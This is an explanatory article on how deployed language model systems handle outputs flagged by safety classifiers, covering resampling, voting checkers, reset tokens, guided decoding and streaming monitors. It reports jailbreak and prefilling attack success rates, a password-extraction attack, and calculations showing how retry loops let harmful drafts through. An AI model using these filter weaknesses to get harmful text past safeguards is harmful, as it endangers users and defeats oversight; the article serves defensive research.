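# Regenerating language model outputs that safety classifiers flag, and what it does to fluency, diversity and directness

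## What happens when a classifier flags a model's output?

Regeneration means producing a new answer after a safety filter has caught the first one. Companies that run chatbots and other language model systems seldom rely on the model's training alone to keep harmful text from users. Many add a safety classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a prompt or an answer is to break a content policy, and set rules for what happens when the score is too high. Some systems show the user an error or an apology. Others generate another answer, edit the first, or send the request to a different model.

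A loop like this selects text that passes the classifier. An answer can pass because it is safe and useful, but also because it is vague or nearly empty. The loop could therefore produce worse prose, answers that are more alike, or answers that don't address the question.

### Why a second try can come out differently

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling procedure then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the computation starts over. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

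P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Two runs of the same prompt will nearly always differ somewhere, because small chances of deviation add up quickly. If the most likely token has a 95% probability at every step, a 200-token answer will contain only the most likely tokens with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

Engineers use a setting called temperature to control how much a model's outputs vary between runs. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 move to about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so regenerating a flagged output just produces the same text again.

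Often, some of the answers a model could give to a prompt break the policy and the rest do not, so the prompt alone doesn't determine whether the model's answer will be harmful. In an example in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a developer requests several answers to one prompt, and the service returns one normally and marks another as filtered. *ProbGuard* (2026) builds a filter on the same idea. It defines the risk of an unfinished answer as the probability that its continuation turns out unsafe, and estimates that probability by sampling continuations. For a regeneration loop, the useful number is the acceptance probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt passes the classifier.

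### From a score to a verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, shows how a classifier can produce a score. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to classify conversations. Its input is a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and its first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that token is the score. Changing the wording of the instruction switches the task from judging the user's message to judging the reply.

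Because the policy is part of the input, "harmful" means "against this particular policy", and a policy can prohibit surprising things. Under Inan and colleagues' sample policy, if someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, even an entirely supportive reply is inappropriate unless it links to health resources.

A filter blocks an output when its score crosses a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters around its Gemini models, gives an example in which a developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the resulting list a harassment probability score of 0.72, which falls in the "medium" band, as does its severity. The filter blocks the list on its strictest setting but would allow it on the most lenient, which blocks only "high"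 scores.

It is tempting to read 0.72 as a 72% chance of harm. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) gives a reason not to. The study fed classifiers inputs with no content at all. When the user's message was a single space, Llama Guard put the probability of "safe" at 75.5%; when it was the lone word "unsafe", the figure dropped to 18.2%. The study then kept the model's reply fixed at a single space and varied the question before it. The probability that the reply was "safe" was 62.1% after harmless questions and 29.0% after harmful ones. A blank reply can't hurt anyone, so part of the score must have come from the question, and no amount of redrawing the answer will remove that part. (Llama Guard is an old model by now, and newer classifiers may behave better.)

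### Why most flags can be wrong

Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes: false positives, where they flag harmless text, and false negatives, where they fail to flag harmful text. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts flagged. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, adds the two measures that researchers report most: precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that are flagged.

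A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags when harmful answers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 9 harmful answers and about 100 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
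| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. Statisticians call this the false positive paradox. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example in which 1,000 people take a test for a rare disease and 11 test positive, but only one of them is ill. The cause is a low base rate, which here means that few answers are harmful to begin with. Harmless answers are so much more common that the 1% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones caught.

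The 10 in 10,000 is an illustration, not a measurement, and changing it changes the result a lot. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same calculation for defences against scams. If a defence catches 90% of attacks and stops 1% of benign interactions, its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence has to cut its false alarm rate to 0.1% to keep precision about the same, at 47.4%. The paper notes that operators rarely know their base rate exactly and recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

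Based on the table, a system that retries after every flag would discard a harmless answer in about 100 of 109 retries. Any effect of retrying on text quality therefore falls mostly on harmless answers.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more harmful text through. Many systems use 0.5, which *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, argues is often a poor choice. Two of its three classifiers had their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at a threshold of around 0.1. But 0.1 may not suit a live product, because F1 depends on the mix of texts in the test. Where harmful text is much rarer than in the test set, a much larger proportion of the texts flagged at that threshold will be false positives.

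### What a system can do after a flag

The options differ mainly in how much of the first answer they keep.

- Block: the system returns nothing, as Google's filter does when it clears the text of the answer.
- Stock reply: the system shows a prepared sentence of apology, which Google, in its guidance for developers, describes as the habit of most popular chatbots.
- Resample: the system draws fresh answers from the same model until one passes or it reaches a retry limit, a method known as rejection sampling.
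- Rewrite: a model or a simple rule changes the offending part and leaves the rest.
- Back up: the system discards the last stretch of an unfinished answer and continues from an earlier point, which engineers call backtracking.
- Pass on: the system sends the request to another, usually less capable, model, known as the fallback.

In their survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) name rejection sampling as the most common strategy for handling unsafe responses at the last stage before the user sees the text. Commercial toolkits let the developer choose how to handle a flagged output. *OnFail Actions*, a documentation page for one such toolkit, Guardrails AI, illustrates the options with the output "damn you!". The "fix" action returns "you!", which contains no profanity but makes no sense. The "re-ask" action sends the text back to a model with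 a note about which words broke the rule.

A developer can also simply log the flag. OpenAI's moderation service returns a flag together with scores between 0 and 1, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. One reason it gives is that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. A system that automatically retries every flagged answer could therefore discard a refusal that its designers wanted.

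The timing of the check also affects what the user sees. When Microsoft's service streams an answer, it shows each segment once it is complete and stops when a segment is flagged, so the user may be left with a partial answer. OpenAI returns scores only after the whole answer has been generated, so a developer can avoid showing a partial answer by waiting for them, but the user then sees the answer later.

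### Where the verdict goes next

A flag can feed back into the system by three routes, and they do different things to the model.

A retry loop uses the classifier's verdict only to trigger a new attempt. According to Google's documentation, its filter gives the model no feedback. If a developer resamples after such a block, the model's probabilities are the same as before, and any change in the text comes from selection. If vague answers pass the filter more often than direct ones, resampling makes them more common among the answers that reach users, but it doesn't teach the model to be vague.

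A conversation loop arises when the verdict or the flagged text stays in the chat history. The model takes the whole history as input on every turn, so anything left there can affect later answers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a flag, or to clear the history, because continuing without a reset will lead to more refusals. Anthropic cites no experiment for this, but it is describing its own product. The re-ask action from Guardrails AI is partly a conversation loop and partly a retry, since it makes a new attempt but adds the reason for the flag to the prompt.

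The training loop is the slowest and has the broadest effect. Developers use classifier verdicts to remove texts from training data or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Deng and colleagues describe both uses. Either one changes the model's output probabilities for every user and every prompt, including prompts that no classifier would have flagged.

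This is why results from one loop are weak evidence about another. If training on classifier scores teaches a model to dodge questions, that doesn't mean a model will dodge them when software merely regenerates its answers.

### Three things that can get worse, and how to measure them

Fluency is whether the text reads as natural, coherent language. Diversity is how much answers differ in wording or meaning, either across several answers to one prompt or across many prompts. An answer is evasive if it avoids the question by being vague, changing the topic or using a stock phrase, without openly refusing. A system can do badly on any one of these and well on the other two.

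The usual proxy for fluency is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a reference language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the reference model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. *Mirostat* (2020), which introduced a way to sample text at a chosen perplexity, justifies its focus on perplexity by citing a large experiment in which people's quality ratings closely tracked how probable the text was.

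But lower perplexity isn't always better. Holtzman and colleagues compared human writing with text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that the human writing had a perplexity of 12.38. Always choosing the most likely token lowered GPT-2's perplexity to 1.50, but 73.66% of the resulting passages got stuck repeating themselves. Sampling from the model's full distribution gave a perplexity of 22.73 and a lot of gibberish. The best text had a perplexity near the human figure. A drop in perplexity after filtering could therefore mean smoother prose or just duller prose, such as a stock apology, which would probably have a very low perplexity.

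Researchers often measure diversity by counting distinct phrases, such as the number of different three-word sequences in a set of answers. A related measure, Self-BLEU, scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of all the others, so a higher score means less diversity. In the GPT-2 experiment, human text scored 0.31, the repetitive text 0.50, and the near-gibberish 0.28, which makes the near-gibberish more diverse than human writing by this measure. A filter that shortens answers can also raise the proportion of distinct phrases simply because there is less room for repetition.

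Phrase counts also miss paraphrase, since ten answers can make the same point in different words. Measures of semantic similarity are meant to fix this. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers, and researchers average the distances between the embeddings. But texts often count as related just because they share a topic. Two answers that recommend opposite treatments for the same illness may therefore get similar embeddings, while an off-topic answer increases the measured diversity.

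Human ratings catch incoherence that the statistics miss, but they don't measure diversity. A person who judges one passage at a time can't tell whether the system gave everyone else the same one. For this reason, Holtzman and colleagues combined ratings with a statistical measure, even though they had collected 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per sampling method.

None of the automatic measures detects evasiveness well. Deng and colleagues quote a chatbot's prepared line for sensitive topics, "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", and note that such avoidance prevents harm but makes users less engaged. The line is fluent and would pass most classifiers. A count of refusal phrases would also miss it because it contains no refusal. A person or a grader model has to read the question and answer together and judge whether the answer addresses the question.

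Even then, how raters score an evasive reply depends on their instructions and on the request. Raters asked whether a reply is safe and polite will score it higher than raters asked whether it answers the question. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, fails the person who asked, and an evasive reply fails them about as much. If the request was for help with a poisoning, many raters would count the same evasive reply as a success.

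## How do systems replace or repair flagged text?

### Drawing the whole answer again

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to replace a flagged answer. The developer sets a threshold and a retry limit, K, and the software then does this:

```
best = nothing
repeat up to K times:
    answer = sample(model, prompt)
    score  = classifier(prompt, answer)
    if score < threshold:
        return answer
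    if best is nothing or score < best.score:
        best = (answer, score)
return best.answer
```

If all K answers score above the threshold, the last line returns the one with the lowest score, so the user receives text that the classifier flagged. That seems reasonable for a recipe site, where nearly every flag will be a false positive, but it seems reckless for a chatbot that people try to trick into explaining how to make a nerve agent. A stock refusal would be better there.

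A harmless request usually needs one answer and one check. A request whose answers keep getting flagged needs K of each, one after another, while the user waits. Generating all K candidates at once shortens the wait, but every request then needs K answers and K checks. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from 2022, worked roughly this way. It generated several replies, dropped those with low safety scores, and showed the user the remaining reply that ranked highest for being sensible, specific and interesting. Ranking for specificity places vague replies lower, whereas a plain retry loop returns the first answer that passes, however vague it is.

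Retrying needs a temperature well above zero so that the second draft differs from the first, but the added randomness also makes the first draft more likely to be unsafe. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two fairly small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and tested them on 1,033 prompts from safety benchmarks. When the models always picked the most likely token, the ordinary version of Llama gave an unsafe answer 5.2% of the time and the ordinary version of Gemma 10.8%. At temperature 1, those figures rose to 14.4% and 25.2%.

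### Putting the answer to a vote

A retry loop depends heavily on its classifier. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, replaced the single classifier with a panel. They set up GPT-3.5 as a customer service bot and gave it an employee password with instructions never to reveal it. One attack prompt got the bot to reveal the password 20 times in 100.

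In one system, n copies of a similar model read the attack and the bot's draft, reason about whether the draft is acceptable, then vote. If k or more reject it, the bot writes a new draft. The checkers run at a temperature above zero so they don't all make the same mistake at once.

To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol generated 50 drafts, 11 of which leaked something about the password, and had 50 checkers vote on each one. A checker approved of a good draft 95.3% of the time and of a bad draft 18.4% of the time. If d is the chance that a checker disapproves, a draft gets through with probability

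P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × dⁱ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i checkers out of n. (The formula printed in the paper has the approval rate where the disapproval rate belongs, but only the version above reproduces the paper's predictions.) With six checkers and a limit of four disapprovals, a bad draft passes about 8% of the time and a good one almost always. Since 22% of drafts were bad to begin with, about 2.2% of the answers that reach the customer should be bad.

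That estimate treats all bad drafts as equally easy to catch. Watts and Sokol also made a more careful estimate that gives each of the 50 drafts its own approval rate, because some bad drafts are more likely than others to be approved. It predicted that 4.2% of accepted answers would be bad. They then ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 answers, and 32 of them (3.2%) were bad.

The final failure rate fell between the two predictions partly because the bot happened to write fewer bad drafts than the estimates assumed, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The bot wrote 1,137 drafts in that run. The checkers correctly rejected 136 bad drafts, wrongly rejected one good draft, and let through 32 bad ones. So 168 drafts were bad, or about 15%, while the estimates assumed 22%. The checkers missed 19% of the bad drafts, more than twice the 8% in the simple estimate.

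Running one checker cost 1.41 times as much as writing the draft, so a draft with six checkers costs 9.5 times as much as an unchecked one. Counting rejected drafts, each accepted answer in the test cost nearly 11 times as much as an unchecked draft.

Watts and Sokol extrapolate a long way from this, to a failure rate of one in a trillion. Reaching it would take 41 times the compute of an unchecked answer on the simple estimate, and about 160 times on the careful one. Neither figure is very reliable, because eleven bad drafts from a single prompt can't reveal a rare kind of leak that nearly every checker approves, and extra votes would do little to stop such a leak. The experiment does support the more modest claim that several unreliable checkers can do better than one if their errors are partly independent.

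### Starting over partway through

Resampling and voting both wait for a complete answer. With backtracking, the model can abandon an answer after a few words.

Zhang and colleagues added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software discards everything before it and shows the user only what follows. The model learns when to use the token through two stages of training.

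The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. For prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, they cut off the unsafe answer at a point where Llama Guard 2 already judged it unsafe. They trained the model to follow this fragment with the reset token and the safe answer, but not to produce the fragment itself, since that would have made unsafe openings more likely.

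The next step was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In some pairs, the preferred text starts unsafely, resets and ends safely, while the other continues to an unsafe end. Other pairs discourage needless resets by matching a preferred safe answer that has no reset with a text that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe. The training data mixed 1,367 safety pairs with 12,260 pairs of ordinary requests. An even split had made the models much less helpful in early trials.

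After imitation training alone, Gemma reset on only 2.4% of the safety prompts and Llama on 0.2%. After preference training, they reset on 60.6% and 49.9%. The rate of unsafe answers was then 6.1% for Gemma and 1.5% for Llama, compared with 10.8% and 5.2% for models that had the same training without resets. Llama Guard 2 helped to build the training data and also labelled the test answers, so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier.

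Llama now restarted half of its answers to the safety prompts, although the ordinary version answered only about one in twenty of them unsafely. Many of those resets probably discarded a harmless opening, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some did. On these prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of this slowdown and kept a similar level of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma and rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama.

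After a reset, the discarded opening stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help the model steer away from it. A retry starts without that text. When Zhang and colleagues let the ordinary models answer twice and kept the safer answer, the result was still less safe than a single answer from the models with resets.

Resets protect against some attacks much better than others. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help. This worked 85% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% of the time on the version with resets, as expected, since the training taught the model to recover from a bad opening. Even with resets, AutoDAN, an automated method for writing manipulative prompts, succeeded 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma.

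### Deleting only the bad part

Regenerating a whole response wastes usable text when the violation comes late. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, give the example of pages of correct code that contain one offensive comment. Their model produces a token for the type of violation, then a command to delete the last X tokens. The display software removes those tokens and joins the earlier text to whatever the model writes next, but the model doesn't rewind its own computation. If the software displays text a few words behind the model, the user may never see the deleted part.

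To build the training examples, the researchers start with good, safe answers and insert a harmful passage where it fits the context. The model learns to respond with the delete command and then the rest of the original answer. An earlier method, in which models wrote the examples from scratch, badly damaged quality. The resulting model won 28.2% of head-to-head comparisons with a standard model, while the model trained on the new examples won 49.4%.

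Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model as critic. The rewards are:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer without deleting anything | +1.0 |
| Deleted a real violation and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted text that was fine | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1.0 |

The scheme penalizes a missed violation more than a needless deletion, so the model should lean towards deleting. If repairs always succeed, deleting has the higher expected reward once the chance of a violation passes about 43%. A clean answer gets no more reward than a violation followed by a good repair. The risk of a failed repair is therefore the only incentive to write safely from the start, although Sel and colleagues write that the scheme encourages this.

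The success rate of an attack that plants harmful text in the middle of an answer fell from 81% to 3% on Llama 3 8B. Training on the supervised examples alone lowered it to 5%, which is less surprising given that those examples are safe answers with harmful text planted in the middle.

A system can also back up without retraining the generator, the model that writes the text. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies token-by-token rejection, in which a second model, the verifier, checks each token as it arrives and the generator redraws any token the verifier rejects. The verifier has to judge whether the unfinished text can still lead to an acceptable whole.

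Checking each token during generation can require far fewer draws than regenerating complete outputs. If the only acceptable output is a string of ten zeros and the generator picks 0 or 1 at random, drawing complete strings until one is right takes 10,240 token draws on average. Using a perfect verifier at each step reduces that average to 20.

A token is sometimes rejected because of an earlier mistake, so Botta and colleagues also let the system erase the last few tokens, up to a fixed number of times, and replace them with the generator's most likely choices. Their verifier is a single layer that takes the generator's internal activations as input. For the first experiment, they trained it on 792 examples, and the generator had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed properly. When the system could erase four tokens at most four times, errors on 10,000 unusual prompts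 fell from about 462 to 200, or from 240 to 179 when the generator already excluded its least likely tokens.

On a more realistic task, writing test cases for a Python function, the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, so the gain came from the verifier's judgement and not from backing up alone. Botta and colleagues didn't test this on harmful text, where judging whether a half-written paragraph about household chemicals can still end acceptably is much harder than checking whether a string of brackets is valid.

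Checking word by word also changes how often each acceptable text comes out. Take strings of three random digits, each 0 or 1, where the only forbidden string is 111. Redrawing whole strings gives each of the seven permitted strings a 1 in 7 chance. Word-by-word rejection allows the opening 11 and then forces a 0, so 110 comes out 1 time in 4 and each of the others 1 time in 8. In prose, the equivalent would be an answer that leads up to the forbidden detail and then avoids it.

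### Changing the next-word probabilities

Classifier-guided decoding tries to prevent the flag by making unsafe continuations less likely at each step. The idea follows from Bayes' rule:

P(next token | text so far, safe) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(safe | text so far and next token)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right, and a classifier supplies the second. Suppose a model is writing a cleaning recipe and gives "bleach" a 60% chance of being the next word and "vinegar" 40%. If the classifier puts the chance of a safe text at 20% after "bleach" and 90% after "vinegar", the products are 0.12 and 0.36. Rescaling them to add up to one gives "bleach" a 25% chance and "vinegar" 75%.

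Early methods differed in where the safety signal came from. PPLM (2019) used a classifier to adjust the language model's internal activations before each token. GeDi (2020) used a smaller language model that could write in both a wanted and an unwanted style, and compared how likely each candidate token was under the two. DExperts (2021) used two extra models, one tuned on acceptable text and one on toxic text, and added the difference between their scores to the main model's scores. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent related method, SafeDecoding, which shifts the probabilities towards those of a safety-tuned expert model for only the first few tokens.

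Reweighting every token is slow. *SafeNudge* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) tested a modified version of FUDGE, a 2021 method that applies the formula above. This version took 0.647 seconds per token, compared with 0.226 for the unprotected model, and lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 78.8% to 71.5%. FUDGE's developers did not make this version and might have got better results.

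SafeNudge changes the text that the probabilities depend on and leaves the probability formula alone. A classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. If the score passes the threshold, the software inserts a passage, hidden from the user, in which the model apologises for nearly writing something unsafe and promises a safe response. The software then repeats the last few words of the answer, and the model continues from there. In one example, the answer to a request for a conspiracy website still begins "for the purpose of", but after the nudge it continues with "education and exposure". The sentence still reads properly, although its purpose changes halfway through.

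Fonseca and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They simulated successful jailbreaks by forcing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its answers to harmful requests with a phrase like "Sure, here is a". With the nudges, the share of answers that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated unsafe fell from 78.8% to 41.5%. WildGuard also triggered the nudges in that comparison, so its ratings weren't an independent check. When Llama Guard rated the answers instead, the share fell from 55.4% to 27.3%. The nudges also hurt performance on ordinary tasks, lowering the score on a test of following instructions from 60.8% to about 55%.

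The nudge reduced unsafe answers much less in a version of the same model that its makers had tuned to stop refusing. WildGuard classified 98.5% of that model's answers as unsafe without nudges and 93.5% with them. This suggests that the hidden passage works mostly by reactivating safety training that the jailbreak had bypassed, so it has less effect on a model with little of that training left.

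Howard and colleagues found that a high temperature can turn a refusal into an answer. At temperature 2, seven models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave when always choosing the most likely token. This makes it riskier for a retry loop to discard a wrongly flagged refusal, because the retry may answer the request.

Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, begins by generating a few tokens at zero temperature. If those tokens match the opening of a known refusal, the system completes the refusal and returns it. Otherwise it discards the tokens and samples an answer at the usual high temperature. A few tokens are enough because refusals are so uniform. Of the 91 refusals that the model Qwen2.5-7B gave to one group of harmful prompts, 87 began with the same four words. The method preserved 98.3% of refusals and typically made other requests take 2.2% to 4.3% longer. It doesn't change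 the next-word probabilities for requests that pass the gate. However, it can't help with harmful requests that the model would answer at zero temperature, and it also preserves mistaken refusals.

Text diffusion models need a different kind of guidance because they don't write from left to right. They begin with a row of blanks and fill in and revise many positions at once over a series of steps. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer this process with a collection of 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts and no classifier. At each guided step, the software measures how closely the current draft matches each unsafe text, and combines the texts into a prediction of what an unsafe answer would contain at every position. It then moves the model's prediction away from that one:

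safe prediction = model's prediction + β × (model's prediction − unsafe prediction)

The weight β grows as the draft resembles the collection more, and the calculation uses log probabilities. The guidance runs only during an early part of the process because previous work found that keeping it strong to the end can damage quality.

The gains were moderate. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, unsafe outputs fell from 38.4% to 32.6% for one model and from 19.8% to 14.8% for another. Results varied widely between attacks. For LLaDA-1.5, one attack's success rate fell from 43.6% to 29.0%, while another's fell only from 64.3% to 62.8%.

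In tests of a related model, LLaDA-Instruct, on plain jailbreak prompts, guidance cut refusals from 87.4% to 6.6%, yet successful attacks stayed at around 4%. So most of the guided answers were neither refusals nor harmful enough to count as successful attacks. They could have been helpful redirections, evasive answers or nonsense, and the two percentages don't show which. Yusuf and colleagues also caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style.

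### Judging an unfinished answer

A system that acts before an answer is complete has to classify partial text, since waiting for the whole answer would bring back the delay that streaming is meant to avoid. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues set out to train a classifier for unfinished answers.

An ordinary classifier is unreliable for deciding whether to stop an answer partway through, because it was trained on complete texts with one label each and scores a fragment as if it were the whole answer. It may flag "To make this poison, first", though the next words might be "call the police". It may also flag a harmful answer too late, since such answers often open with harmless material, and most of the harmful text has been displayed by the time the classifier flags it.

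Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If the system checks a 300-token answer at every token, any one of 300 scores can cross the threshold and flag the answer. Li and colleagues tested a classifier called ModernBERT on complete and partial answers. It caught about 96% of the harmful answers in both cases, but it wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless answers when it checked them whole and 9.3% when it checked them in progress.

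FineHarm is a data set built so that classifiers could learn from partial text. It has about 29,000 prompts with answers, and labels for individual words as well as whole answers. A language model first marked which sentences in an answer were harmful. Software then labelled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in those sentences as harmful and left out function words such as prepositions. Only about a third of the words in a harmful answer are labelled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

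These labels are crude. In a harmful sentence about putting a bomb in a kitchen, "kitchen" counts as a harmful word. Li and colleagues had tried two more refined methods, including asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but found on inspection that neither gave reasonable labels. Only 160 of the data set's nearly 13,000 harmful answers followed harmless prompts, so it is better evidence about catching jailbreaks than about catching accidental harm.

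The monitor that Li and colleagues trained on this data scores each token as it arrives. During training, it also had to predict whether the whole answer was harmful, and it was penalized when that prediction disagreed with its token scores, for instance if it called an answer harmful but none of its tokens. This pushes the token scores to reflect whether the whole answer is likely to be harmful. In use, the monitor stops the answer after flagging k tokens. A larger k means fewer false alarms but more missed harmful answers. Li and colleagues report that the monitor achieved an average F1 score above 0.95 across harmful and harmless answers after reading, on average, only the first 18% of the tokens. This is close to what classifiers achieve on complete text.

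Even a perfect monitor only determines when to intervene. The system must then stop, back up, start again or steer the output, and each method affects the text differently. The table compares the designs, with figures from the tests above where they exist.

| Design | Delay for the user | Extra computation | Does the user see text withdrawn? | Where a seam can appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample up to K times | Up to K answers in a row | Up to K answers and K checks | No, if the system waits for a pass | None within the answer |
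| Generate many and rank | About one answer, if candidates run in parallel | Every candidate, on every request | No | None within the answer |
| Voting checkers | One answer and one round of votes per attempt | Nearly 11 times an unchecked answer, with six checkers | No, if the system waits for approval | None within the answer |
| Reset token | About one second on safety prompts | About 12% fewer useful tokens per second on safety prompts | Yes, unless the system holds back the opening | Between a discarded opening that the user saw and the new answer |
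| Delete the last X tokens | A short buffer | The deleted tokens | Only if the deletion is longer than the buffer | Where the deleted passage was |
| Word-by-word rejection with backtracking | A check at every token, plus redone tokens | A small verifier and the redone tokens | Only if the system shows tokens before it settles them | Where redone words meet the older text |
| Reweighting each token | Nearly three times as long per token in one test | A classifier score for many candidate tokens at each step | No | No single place, but word choice can be odd throughout |
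| Hidden nudge | 8% to 31% longer per token on jailbreak prompts | A running check and a short hidden passage | No | At the nudge, where the answer changes purpose |
| Refusal gate | 2% to 4% longer for requests that pass | A few discarded tokens | No | None within the answer |
| Guidance for diffusion models | Some extra time at each guided step | A comparison with 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts at each guided step | No, if the user sees only the finished text | No single place |
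| Streaming monitor that stops the answer | Almost none | A check at every token | Sometimes, and otherwise the answer just breaks off | At the cut, often in mid-sentence |

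## What do repeated attempts do to the odds of harm and the range of answers?

The effect of a retry loop on the answers people receive depends on the probability p(y) that the model writes the answer y to a given prompt, and the probability a(y) that the classifier passes that answer. With an ordinary classifier and a fixed threshold, a(y) is either 1 or 0. A panel of voting checkers may approve an answer on one run and reject it on the next, so its a(y) can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

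The first draft is y and passes with probability p(y)a(y). Adding this up over all possible answers gives the acceptance probability:

Z = Σ p(y)a(y)

If the first draft fails, which happens with probability 1 − Z, the loop starts again with the same prompt and the same chances. Without a retry limit, it returns y with probability

p(y)a(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y)a(y) / Z

On average the loop needs 1/Z drafts, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

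If retries stop after K attempts, a share (1 − Z)ᴷ of requests never get a passing answer, where Z is the chance that a single attempt passes. Lowering the limit leaves more requests without a passing answer, but it doesn't change the mix of answers that pass, so they are no safer or more varied.

With a yes-or-no filter that passes a fraction Z of drafts, each passing answer becomes 1/Z times as likely as before and every other answer disappears. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this shift by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability over the answers the new system gives. That ratio is always 1/Z, so the divergence is −log Z. In natural logarithms, it is 0.11 if 90% of drafts pass, 0.69 if half do, and 4.6 if 1% do.

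Some systems draw n answers and return the one with the best score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this moves the distribution by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and 2.05 for n = 20, the latter about the same as for a filter that passes 13% of drafts. The true figure can be much lower, for example when the model nearly always writes the same answer and choosing the best of 20 changes very little.

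The divergence measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction. A filter that removes the harmful half of a model's answers has the same divergence, 0.69, as one that removes the useful half.

### Retries can multiply leaks

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful drafts and 2% of harmless ones, and passes the rest. The table compares an ordinary prompt, for which 1% of drafts are harmful, with a successful jailbreak, for which 99% are.

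| Retry limit (K) | Ordinary prompt: harmful answer gets through | Ordinary prompt: no draft passes | Jailbreak: harmful answer gets through | Jailbreak: no draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500% | 2.9% | 4.95% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 0.0515% | 0.09% | 9.6% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 0.0515% | under 0.0001% | 18.1% | 78.3% |
| No limit | 0.0515% | 0% | 83.5% | 0% |

Retrying barely changes the chance of a harmful answer on the ordinary prompt, because 97% of first drafts pass. On the jailbreak, the loop replaces each flagged draft with another that is almost certainly harmful and has its own 5% chance of passing. Without a limit, the loop runs until a draft passes, which takes about 17 drafts on average. Harmful drafts that pass outnumber harmless ones by about five to one, so a filter that stops 95% of harmful drafts lowers the chance of a harmful answer only from 99% to about 83%.

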